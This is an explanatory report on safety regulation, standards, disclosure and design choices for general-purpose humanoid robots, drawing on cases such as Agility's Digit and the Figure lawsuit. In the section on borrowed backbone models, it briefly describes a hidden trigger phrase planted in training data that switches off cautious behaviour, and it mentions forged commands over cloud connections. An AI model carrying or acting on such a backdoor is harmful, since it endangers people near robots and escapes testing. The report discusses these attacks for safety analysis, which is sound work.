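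Late standards were one reason for the delay. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The French occupational-safety organisation Eurogip notes that machinery makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has AI standards of its own. Most of the AI Act standards do not exist yet either.

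The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers liability after an injury. As adopted in 2024, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. To judge whether a product is defective, courts consider its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. Makers remain liable for defects caused by software updates under their control.

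The Directive's rules on evidence may matter most for robots with learned policies. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is at least likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. An opaque policy can therefore hurt the maker's case as well as the claimant's. These rules give makers a reason to keep better records than the Machinery Regulation requires, although makers who expect those records to be damaging may prefer to keep fewer.

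### Standards for walking robots, service robots and AI

If a maker follows a harmonised standard, its robot is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. There is still no such standard for walking robots. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the British standards body's notice of the original proposal for a standard, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial settings.

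ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap for dynamically stable industrial robots, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft open for consultation (stage 30.20), well short of publication. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, work began in July 2025 and is expected to take three years. On that schedule, the standard would appear around mid-2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation begins to apply. The European adoption process began on 9 January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN.

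For now, makers of walking robots have to interpret the law themselves. The Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the hazard as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and a loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation. A humanoid that collapses when it loses power has difficulty meeting either requirement. The Regulation does allow some flexibility, since an operational stop may leave the power on if the control system monitors the stop. Where the state of the art can't meet a requirement, the design must come as close as possible.

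ISO 25785-1 is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under a person's control. The standard would cover a humanoid that walks by itself but not the same humanoid steered throughout by a remote operator, which could fall on someone just as easily. Part 1 deals with the robot, and a planned Part 2 will deal with the application. A separate ISO working draft covers robots that do not need to balance, such as most mobile manipulators.

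The revised ISO 13482 is much closer to completion. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people, and excludes industrial and medical applications. ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval (stage 50.00) in June 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a trade magazine's guide, described both standards as unpublished in September. The testing company Intertek already refers to a 2026 edition in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so publication may be near.

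The starting point for AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by how close they come to a safety function, from AI that makes decisions within the function to AI kept so separate that it cannot interfere. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second needs additional measures, and no known set of measures is sufficient for the third. A large vision-language-action (VLA) model controlling a protective stop would probably belong to the third class at present. ISO and IEC began a follow-up series, TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

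### One robot in a factory and a care home

Suppose a humanoid robot that walks by itself carries boxes in a car-parts factory, and its owner later moves it to a care home to carry meal trays. Its body, weight and control policy stay the same.

In the factory, ISO 25785-1 would apply to the robot once ISO publishes it, and Part 2 would apply to how the factory uses the robot. ISO 10218 is relevant to the arms' work. ISO 13482 does not apply because the setting is industrial. In the care home, residents and visitors move about freely, so ISO 13482 covers the robot and ISO 25785-1 does not. DIN describes ISO 13482 as a complement to ISO 10218, which is for industrial environments only. If the staff ask the robot to guide a resident through rehabilitation exercises, that may count as a medical application, which ISO 13482 excludes.

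The Machinery Regulation applies in both the factory and the care home, but the evidence behind the CE mark may not be valid for both. A risk assessment based on trained adults in safety shoes is of little use for judging the risk to a frail resident who reaches for the robot's arm to steady herself. If the maker's instructions mention only factories, the care home is using the robot outside its intended use. The maker had to consider use in a care home only if it was readily predictable, as it probably would be for a machine sold as general-purpose.

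### China and the United States

China is writing standards specifically for humanoids. In August 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). They would cover how abilities are tested and graded, unique identifiers for robots, particular uses, safety and ethics. In June MIIT had consulted on ways to evaluate humanoids' work in appliance factories and on requirements for humanoids in electrical substations, where, according to Xinhua, wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points.

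The national standards that China has approved so far mainly cover what the robots can do. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists six that take effect on 1 April 2027, covering general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms for testing. The perception standard, which the robot makers Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi helped draft, is a "recommended" standard meant to make products easier to compare.

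Compulsory standards may follow. On 2 December 2026 MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) proposed nine and gave the public one week to comment. Their subjects include electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. Xinhua reports that the ethics standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots, ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have both a switch that turns off their emotional mode and an identity code that nobody can alter. These are plans to write standards, so nobody can yet judge how strict they will be. MIIT also promotes the industry, which gives it reasons both to write rules quickly and to keep them light. In June it helped launch a programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units.

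In the United States, no federal agency approves general-purpose robots for ordinary work before they are sold, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Voluntary standards therefore carry some legal weight, because a published standard can help show that an industry recognised a hazard. The duty offers less protection against new dangers, such as a learned policy that misreads an instruction. It covers only employees, so care-home residents and families at home depend on consumer-protection and liability law instead.

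### Voluntary standards or binding rules

Advocates of voluntary standards argue that the technology is changing too fast for detailed law. Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, has urged American policymakers to prefer voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks to binding regulation. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, wants to build on work already under way at standards bodies such as ISO and ASTM, according to Le Fil Robotique. Novanta argues on technical grounds that standards should define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them, so that the standards don't block advances in AI-driven control. In Europe, Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly provided extra time.

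Trade unions are mainly concerned with who bears the risk when the technology fails. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI brake does not recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver stops just in time, but no record exists to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Ståhl and Romani want binding rules on testing, traceability and human oversight, and they want those who design, make and deploy the machine to be responsible for it. In their view, standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

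Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and neither bases its case on injury figures for general-purpose robots. They disagree less than their slogans suggest, because the Machinery Regulation already states outcomes and leaves most technical detail to voluntary standards. Missed deadlines for AI standards support the industry's complaint that laws can set requirements before engineers know how to meet them. But the unions' argument seems stronger for hazards that no standard yet addresses. In a voluntary system, a maker who never thought about choking has no standard to follow and no duty to look for the hazard before sale. Where the Machinery Regulation applies, the maker has to identify foreseeable hazards and document what it did about them, though for most robots no outsider has to read that documentation before sale.

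## Is robot autonomy growing faster than transparency and safety checks?

Robots seem to be gaining autonomy faster than their makers publish evidence that their protective equipment works. It is harder to judge whether makers are also falling behind in fitting that equipment, partly because outsiders have so few figures.

### More tasks, longer hours and fewer barriers

The warehouse humanoid Digit is a good test case because its maker, Agility Robotics, has described how the safety equipment changed from one generation to the next. Digit's paid work so far has mostly been moving materials. In one of Schaeffler's car-parts factories, it carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, a trip of about a minute. The robot there has no equipment for detecting people, so it works behind a plexiglass wall.

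On 15 September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, the first Digit intended for work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) lists its jobs as loading machines, sorting parts, arranging them in sequence and inspecting them. The robot can carry 50 pounds, up from about 35, and takes several kinds of hand, including a claw and a five-fingered one. According to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, engineers have shown it swapping its own hands in the lab. Integrators normally revisit the risk assessment after this kind of change, but a robot that swapped its hands at work would be making the change itself.

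Digit's working day is getting longer too. At Schaeffler, it works two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine, which would allow almost 22 hours of work a day, and Agility's target is 20. But longer hours don't necessarily mean less human help. The Robot Report notes that Agility's fleet software lets people monitor and support the robots remotely, so a robot could complete a 20-hour day even if it called for help every ten minutes.

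By September 2026, Digit was working at nine customer sites and had logged more than 65,000 hours. Every deployed Digit has worked behind barriers, however, so the record contains very little evidence about how the robot behaves beside people. Even hours spent working beside people would be weaker evidence of safety than one might hope, for statistical reasons explained later.

Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, makes the commercial case for removing the barriers. He argues that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. Agility had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 but has about $300 million in multi-year orders to fill.

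As the industry moves away from safety barriers, the planned increase in robot autonomy near people is much larger than the increase so far. Agility's Digit 5 will not ship until 2027, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*. Koetsier also expects humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months, in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026). 1X already sells its home robot, NEO, but a remote operator controls it.

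### How Digit 5 protects people

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, Digit's only safety function as late as the third generation was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, which created a new danger because Digit would fall over if it lost contact with the controller. The company next added an onboard safety controller, a dedicated industrial computer that can step in when the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a controlled stop and a pendant that lets staff at the site intervene. Agility concluded that these measures still could not guarantee people's safety, and it kept the barriers.

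Digit 5 adds software, running on an NVIDIA computer, that detects people nearby and makes the robot stop or sit down if necessary. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when someone comes round a corner. This makes sense for a robot that cannot safely switch off while standing, since it has less far to fall when kneeling. Digit 5 also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves.

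Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety", meaning that robots share a space with people at a safe distance. This is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to the force limits that allow a cobot to touch someone.

Blind corners are a hard case for Digit 5. Suppose the robot needs one second to recognise a person and kneel. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in that time, so the robot has to see them from more than 1.6 m away, which the corner may make impossible. Sensors elsewhere in the building could help. Koetsier reports that Agility has teamed up with FORT Robotics, a safety company whose systems can extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. FORT also supplies a pendant that lets a manager stop the robot instantly, but this works only if the manager is watching, and a manager is less likely to watch constantly over a 20-hour working day.

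The one-second figure is invented, because neither Agility's article nor Claims Journal's launch report gives the real one. Both also omit the distance at which the robot detects people and how often it misses someone. With those numbers, an outsider could repeat the protective-distance calculation from cobot safety and see whether the robot stops in time. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an executive who appears to be from Agility calls cooperative safety a hard problem and says "we have solved it". Nobody outside the company can check that claim without knowing how often the robot fails to detect people.

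Agility seems to know which measurements matter. It wants developers to measure how often their AI detection fails, communicate the remaining risk, and monitor robots in use in case a model's performance drifts. Agility wrote its article before the launch, so the lack of Digit 5 results is understandable, but it would be much harder to excuse once the robot is working next to people.

Outside organisations have started to check Digit's safety. In November 2025, Agility Robotics announced that Digit had passed an "OSHA-recognized" safety field inspection, but that was ten months before the company unveiled Digit 5. Agility has joined an NVIDIA inspection programme for the new robot. NVIDIA says six certification companies, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise the programme's laboratory as part of their own process. *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*,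 from humanoid.guide, explains that the laboratory helps companies prepare for certification, so taking part does not certify a robot. NVIDIA also sells the computer that runs the robot's human detection, so it has an interest in the result.

### What makers publish

The table lists five kinds of evidence that would help an outsider judge a robot. A system card is a developer's description of a system's abilities, tests and risks.

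| Evidence | What Agility's account and the press coverage contain |
|---|---|
| Test results | A description of the protective functions, without error rates or stopping distances |
| Incidents | Total hours of operation, without a count of falls, contacts or emergency stops |
| Outside checks | One inspection of an earlier model, and plans to prepare Digit 5 for certification |
| System card | A history of the safety equipment, with few details of the AI models or their training |
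| Remote operation | A fleet system that allows remote support, without the share of time in which people use it |

Agility may well give customers more safety information in private than it publishes. Its buyers are factories with safety engineers who can ask for stopping distances, but a family buying a home robot has to rely on public documents.

Physical Intelligence's papers on π0.5 and π0.7 describe the networks and their training data in detail, but the scores measure reliability, so readers learn little about the danger to a person standing next to the robot. Agility describes its emergency stops but discloses very little about its policy. Judging a general-purpose robot would require both kinds of information about the same machine.

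Much of the public evidence about humanoids still consists of videos, and many don't make clear whether the robot was acting by itself. In November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla also makes a humanoid, dismissed most such demonstrations as staged and gave an example involving an apple. Müller's *Figure AI* reports that Brett Adcock, chief executive of Figure, a Californian company developing humanoids for homes, replied with a video of his robot performing the scene. A video like this can show that a robot did something once, but not how many attempts failed or what the robot would have done if someone had reached for the apple at the same moment.

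### A comparison with software agents

Researchers have measured disclosure more systematically for software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer) than for robots. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 chat, browser and workplace agents. None of these agents is a robot, so the results apply to robots only by analogy.

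Leon Staufer of Cambridge and his colleagues chose 30 agents that were publicly available and easy to use, from developers worth more than $1 billion. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each one in public sources and correspondence with developers, up to the end of 2025. Developers had published a system card for only four agents. They had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 and no data from outside testing for 23. Thirteen agents had what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of those.

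These figures are good evidence that disclosure was poor, but not that it gets worse as autonomy rises. If only five agents in the whole index had published internal safety results, and the four highly autonomous ones were among them, then the rate was four in 13 for the most autonomous agents and one in 17 for the rest. However, browser agents, which operated at the highest levels of autonomy, lacked 64% of the safety-related information, compared with 63% for workplace agents and 43% for chat agents. Staufer describes a widening gap between deployment and safety evaluation, but the published figures are for one date and can't show how fast either is changing.

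A lack of transparency may be a bigger problem for robots than for chat agents. Anyone with a subscription can try to make a chat agent misbehave, but testing a humanoid the same way requires the robot itself, a space where it can fall safely, and probably the maker's cooperation. Outsiders therefore depend more on what the maker chooses to publish.

Staufer's main complaint also applies fairly directly to robots. He objects that developers document the underlying language model but say little about the agent built on it, although much of the risk comes from the agent's tools, memory and planning. A robot maker could likewise publish a thorough evaluation of its VLA and leave out the robot's hands, load and stopping time.

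### What safety researchers study

Academic research fills some of the gaps, though unevenly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, giving way on contact, and coping with faults and falls. Fewer covered cybersecurity and software reliability, standards, or ethical and social questions such as trust and data protection. Sárosi also found that researchers were slow to adopt the key safety standards.

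Putting physical safety first is reasonable when a falling robot can injure someone, but the neglected subjects become more important once robots work without barriers. An attacker who takes over a robot in a workcell can damage goods and stop production, but in a kitchen the same attack can hurt a child. Semantic hazards, such as the uncut blueberry, do not have their own heading among the review's four subjects. The review covers only published research, so it does not measure how much companies work on these problems internally.

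### Injuries and near misses

In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, summarised in humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, humanoid makers said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by one of these robots. Recent mishaps include a robot that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), so their falls would release over a third more energy than falls from the same height by today's average humanoid.

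The makers' statement is somewhat reassuring, since a death would be hard to hide. Non-fatal injuries are easier to miss, and makers have little reason to look for them.

An injury count also means little without a measure of exposure, such as the hours that robots spend within reach of people. No one seems to keep a common count of those hours. Almost none of Agility's 65,000 hours would qualify, because barriers separate its robots from people, while one robot that entertained diners for four hours a night could add more than 1,000 hours a year. China has 95% of the humanoid market, according to Koetsier, so figures from American makers alone would leave out most of the robots.

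Barriers do not protect people who have a reason to cross them. In 1979 a robotic transfer vehicle at a Ford plant killed Robert Williams, the first person known to have died in a robot accident. He had climbed into the storage racks to fetch parts by hand because the robot was not working properly. Humanoids will also jam, drop things and stop in awkward places, and someone will have to go in and fix the problem.

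While serious injuries remain rare, near misses would be more informative, if companies recorded and shared them. Koetsier quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who puts humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems for collecting failures and using them in development. iMerit sells data services, so it would benefit if robot makers agreed. Still, companies can easily keep near misses to themselves, and some of the most detailed public claims about near misses with humanoids have come from a lawsuit.

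### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure had dismissed him in September. Gruendel says this was retaliation for his safety warnings, and he wants damages and a jury trial.

Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* details the complaint. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He says that a malfunctioning robot punched a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee, and that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. He also alleges that employees stood near the robots without the required barriers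 or reliable emergency stops, and that the company had no incident-reporting system when he arrived. By his account, Figure dropped an emergency stop's certification and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

Gruendel presented a safety plan to two prospective investors who went on to fund Figure, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2025). He alleges that Figure "gutted" the plan in the same month that the investment closed. The round valued the company at $39 billion.

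Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. In his complaint, however, Gruendel says he received a raise and a favourable review weeks before his dismissal. The case seems to be unresolved, as no ruling or settlement appears to be public and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock, still featured the lawsuit in December 2026.

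These are one side's claims in a dispute over money, and a court may reject them. The skull-fracture claim is less damning than it sounds, because many ordinary industrial arms are strong enough to kill and factories manage the danger by keeping people away. The allegations about missing barriers and unreliable stops matter more, because those safeguards would protect people from a strong robot. Gruendel was more positive in public than in his complaint, praising Figure's "safety-forward approach" to product development in June 2025, though he was writing about its battery.

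The dispute illustrates how little outsiders can check for themselves. With published impact tests and an incident log, they could assess much of the complaint without waiting for a trial. The lawsuit appears in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, as *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), only because an employee fell out with his employer.

### The case that checks are keeping up

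Digit's history is evidence against the simple version of the claim that robot autonomy is growing faster than transparency and safety checks. Agility Robotics added protection with each generation and kept the barriers while the robot could not detect people. By its own account, it is removing them only now that it has a replacement. In March 2025, Agility announced that it had added an emergency stop on the robot and a fail-safe link for safety signals. Engineers can calculate how often equipment of this kind is likely to fail, but they cannot do so for the neural network that detects people, which has to replace the barriers.

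Agility's care over safety does not show that other robot makers are careful. Agility argues that companies whose robots bump into people, including children, in demonstrations have not prioritised safety. It has a commercial reason to say so, because it promotes safety when selling to factories, while some of its rivals plan to sell robots for the home.

Another argument is that the missing standard for robots that balance is no cause for alarm, because standards always follow products. Committees need experience before they can set sensible limits, and the makers have much of it. Agility leads some of the work on the new standards, which brings in knowledge nobody else has but also gives the company a say in the rules for its own robot. The makers also disagree with each other. The Information reports a rift among roboticists over how strict the standards for humanoids should be.

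The history of cobots partly supports the argument. Numerical limits on contact arrived 20 years after the first cobots, but in the meantime integrators could assess each job in advance. They cannot do that for a robot that takes a new instruction every hour, so a late standard leaves more of that robot's work unchecked.

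## Which design choices make robots more autonomous but harder to check?

Late standards are part of the problem, but some robots are also hard to check by design. Sinha and colleagues argued in September 2026 that developers have to build safety in at every stage, from collecting training data to choosing hardware, and can't add it after a capable robot exists. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, so makers' actual design choices are a better test of the argument. Most of these choices make the robot more capable, but a few mainly help the maker avoid embarrassment.

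### One network or separate modules

In a traditional robot, separate modules find objects in the camera images, plan a path, and drive the joints along it. Engineers can test each module alone because they know what it should produce. In an end-to-end design, a single trained network turns images into movements, and nobody specifies what its internal layers pass to each other.

Humanoids provide the best case for the end-to-end design. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure points out that lifting something changes a robot's balance and stepping forward changes its reach. Separate controllers for arms and legs therefore have to take turns, so the robot walks, stops, stabilises, reaches, grasps and then walks again. Figure's humanoid walks and handles objects at the same time. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reports that, in a demonstration released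 on 27 January 2026, it unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot.

Figure replaced 109,504 lines of C++ code with a network of 10 million parameters that keeps the robot balanced. The network is harder to verify, though that much code isn't easy to verify either. In the code, an engineer can find the line that limits how far a knee bends, test it, and see whether a later version changed it, but the network has no such line.

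This matters for safety because a humanoid relies on its balance controller to stay upright when it stops. Figure trained the new controller entirely in simulation and says it makes every motion smooth, safe and stable, but does not report how often the robot falls.

### A dropped glass

Suppose a robot picks up a wet tumbler weighing 300 grams, and the tumbler slips out of its gripper. Friction from two fingers has to carry the weight. If *m* is the mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* the coefficient of friction, each finger must press with a force of at least:

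*F* = *mg* / 2*μ*

With an assumed *μ* of 0.4 for dry glass, the required force is 3.7 N. If water halves *μ*, the required force rises to 7.4 N. A robot that presses with 5 N will hold a dry tumbler but drop a wet one.

In a modular robot, the stored record might look like this:

| Component | What the record contains | Fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | "Tumbler, dry", in the correct position | Yes, the glass was wet |
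| Grip planning | A request for 5 N | No, 5 N is enough for dry glass |
| Path planning | A smooth path that touches nothing | No |
| Gripper control | 5 N requested, 5 N measured | No |

An engineer who suspects that object recognition failed can test this by giving the grip planner the label "wet" and checking whether it specifies enough force. If it does, the team can retrain the recogniser on wet glasses and leave the other components alone.

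Real cases are often less clear. The recogniser is probably a neural network itself, so the engineer may never learn why it failed to detect the water. If the designers never created a category for wet glass, every component worked as designed and the fault lies in the specification.

An end-to-end robot leaves a record of camera images, joint commands and perhaps a written step such as "pick up the glass". From these, an engineer can tell that the gripper closed and the glass slid, but not why. The network may have failed to detect the water, detected it without having learned that water matters, or copied demonstrators who happened to hold glasses loosely. The slip could also be due to chance, since a model like π0.7 starts each chunk of movements from random numbers.

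To establish whether the water affected the movement, the engineer can replay the same images many times, or edit the water out of them and compare the results. But the network may have no number that represents the required grip force, and so no equivalent of the 5 N entry to correct. The usual repair is more training, which can also change how the robot handles plates and knives, so the team has to test those again.

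Hardware limits both end-to-end and modular robots, because software can't respond to a hazard the sensors don't detect. Figure says the fingertips of its latest robot detect forces as small as three grams. An end-to-end robot with such fingertips might well drop fewer glasses than a modular robot without them, even though each drop would be harder to explain.

### A slow planner joined to a fast controller

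Many makers now join two networks, a slow planner that reasons about the task and a fast controller that moves the robot. In the Google DeepMind study *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of adding a planner on simulated tabletop tasks much longer than those in the controller's training data. The controller alone succeeded 25% of the time. A simple planner raised this to 41%, and the best planner setup reached 67%, partly by using contact information that only a simulator can supply. On a real robot, without that information, the controller alone put 3 of 15 pieces of fruit on the right plates, compared with 9 for the simple planner and 12 for the best setup.

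The planner in this study gave its instructions in words, which people can read and store. This design is easier to inspect and also worked better, so transparency doesn't always reduce capability.

Joining two networks creates new ways to fail. Designers have to decide when the planner looks at the scene again. Hu and colleagues compared a fixed timer, a detector that judges whether the step has succeeded, and the planner's own guess at how long the step will take. The detector did well even when it was moderately inaccurate, and the planner's guess did worst. For timers, they recommend intervals of about four to eight seconds, because consulting the planner more often takes a lot of computing.

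A kitchen can change a lot in the eight seconds that each instruction stays in force. Suppose the planner issues the instruction "carry the knife to the sink" and a child walks in one second later. The instruction remains in force for another seven seconds. The controller's cameras capture the child, but its response depends entirely on its training. Hu and colleagues used static scenes and assumed that delays were unimportant, so their results don't show how often this delay would matter.

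π0.7 has a similar lag. Its image generator takes 1.25 seconds to draw what the next step should achieve, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. As the system requests a new picture only every four seconds unless the step changes, the picture in use can rest on a view more than five seconds old.

Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches between the layers can produce unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. Hu and colleagues measured one such mismatch, though it made the robot ineffective rather than dangerous. They gave π0.5 extra training on a single instruction and then had a planner give it instructions. The success rate fell from 73% to 32% because the controller had become less responsive to other instructions. An engineer who tested the two parts separately could have passed both, since the planner wrote sensible instructions and the controller had been trained thoroughly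 on its one task.

Makers also differ in what they pass between the networks. Physical Intelligence uses text and pictures. Figure's planner passes "semantic latents", which are lists of numbers that the controller is trained to use. Figure describes its robot's steps in English, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", but a log of latents wouldn't necessarily include such descriptions. Latents may carry details that are hard to put into words. Figure has published no comparison with a text-based version, so outsiders don't know how much performance it would lose by switching to text.

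### Borrowed knowledge

Robot makers usually build on an existing model, called a backbone, rather than train a network from scratch. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. The backbone supplies knowledge from the web that robot data lack, and helps the robot follow requests like "pick up the object I would use to eat soup".

The robot also inherits the backbone's weaknesses. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically freeze the part that processes images or adjust it only lightly. If that part tends to overlook clear glass, the robot probably will too, and so might a rival company's robot with the same backbone.

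Sinha and colleagues note that roboticists often can't fully see what data a backbone was trained on. An attacker could have planted a phrase in that data, such as "for testing only", that switches off cautious behaviour whenever it appears in an instruction. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, because a tester would have to use the phrase by chance.

Hidden data also make it harder to test whether a robot can handle new tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks that π0.7 had seen in training, and 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. But they concede they can't say definitively which tasks are unseen, since related skills may appear elsewhere in the data under another label. This is a problem even with data the company gathered itself, and the backbone adds a vast collection gathered by others.

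A maker could avoid the problem by training only on robot data it has inspected, but there isn't nearly enough. Open X-Embodiment, a key public collection, has about one million demonstrations from 22 types of robot, and nobody expects them to cover as much as the web does. Google DeepMind is better placed than most makers because it can build on Google's own Gemini models, but its customers and regulators still can't inspect the data used to train them.

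### Learning from success

Most vision-language-action models learn by copying demonstrations. Li and colleagues give the quantity that training minimises:

*L*(*θ*) = −E[ Σ log *π*_θ(*a*_t | *o*_≤t, *l*) ]

Here *a*_t is the demonstrator's movement at time *t*, *o*_≤t is what the robot has sensed up to then, and *l* is the instruction. The network, with parameters *θ*, assigns the movement a probability *π*_θ. The formula adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over each demonstration and averages these sums over all demonstrations (E). Training therefore makes the network more likely to move as the demonstrators did.

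The formula does not measure harm, so the penalty for giving the demonstrator's movement a low probability is the same whether the movement happens beside a child's face or over an empty table.

The choice of demonstrations adds to the problem. Sinha and colleagues say that developers mostly collect and release expert data in which the task succeeded. If no demonstrator ever lost their grip on a glass, the network has no example of what to do when that happens, and the unfamiliar situation may lead it to make a second mistake.

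Developers have good reason to prefer successful examples for training, since a network that copies good and bad examples alike can learn a poor average of the two. Physical Intelligence avoided this by including failures and labelling the data for speed, quality and mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, adding lower-quality data could make a model trained without these labels worse, while the model trained with them kept improving. This method requires people to mark the mistakes.

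That solution works for failed grasps but much less well for injuries, because recording realistic data on a knife passing close to a child, for example, would put a child in danger. Developers can generate such scenes with world models, which are networks that predict what the robot's cameras would record. But according to Sinha and colleagues, these models struggle to predict situations missing from their training data, which include rare accidents.

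### Computing in the cloud

Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor, and its image generator on four. A household robot could hardly carry that equipment, so a product built the same way would probably have to send its camera images elsewhere for processing. Google already offers part of a robot's reasoning as an online service. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that can coordinate tools and several robots. Developers reach it through Google's Gemini interface, according to iClarified's *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini Robotics ER 2 With Multi-Robot Collaboration* (2026). Figure instead runs its software on the robot.

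Running a robot's model in the cloud lets the maker use a larger model and put less computing hardware in each robot, but it also makes the internet connection part of the control system. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 for delays of up to 240 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 24 cm. A home connection can easily stall for longer. Sinha and colleagues write that an attacker on the connection could send false commands or edit a warning sign out of the camera images. A tester therefore has to examine the network connection as well as the robot. The supplier can also change the model on its server without touching the robot.

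Hu and colleagues' results suggest what a robot would lose by keeping its computing on board. The planner's size made little difference, with a 4-billion-parameter planner succeeding in 76% of trials and a 32-billion-parameter one in 73%. Larger controllers, however, followed instructions better than smaller ones. So the planner seems small enough to fit on the robot, even though it can tolerate some delay. The controller can't tolerate that delay, and it benefits more from size. Larger planners may still help with unfamiliar equipment, such as a new coffee machine.

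### New skills after the sale

In *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, Figure says its model adapted to very different jobs with "nothing more than new data". Physical Intelligence needs even less for some tasks. For example, a person talks π0.7 through loading an air fryer, and the company uses those instructions to train the planner to give them in the person's place. In the company's tests on five new tasks, the robot did roughly as well with the planner's instructions as with the person's. A robot could learn a new task this way without anyone assessing its hazards, such as the air fryer's hot basket.

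Whole models also change quickly. On 30 July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model with whole-body control. Version 2.5 followed 103 days later, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. Even if it is, tests of the July model are weak evidence about the November one. In the π0.5 experiment, for example, extra training on one instruction made the robot much worse at others. Sinha and colleagues ask how far developers can train a robot for safety on specific tasks without eroding its broad competence.

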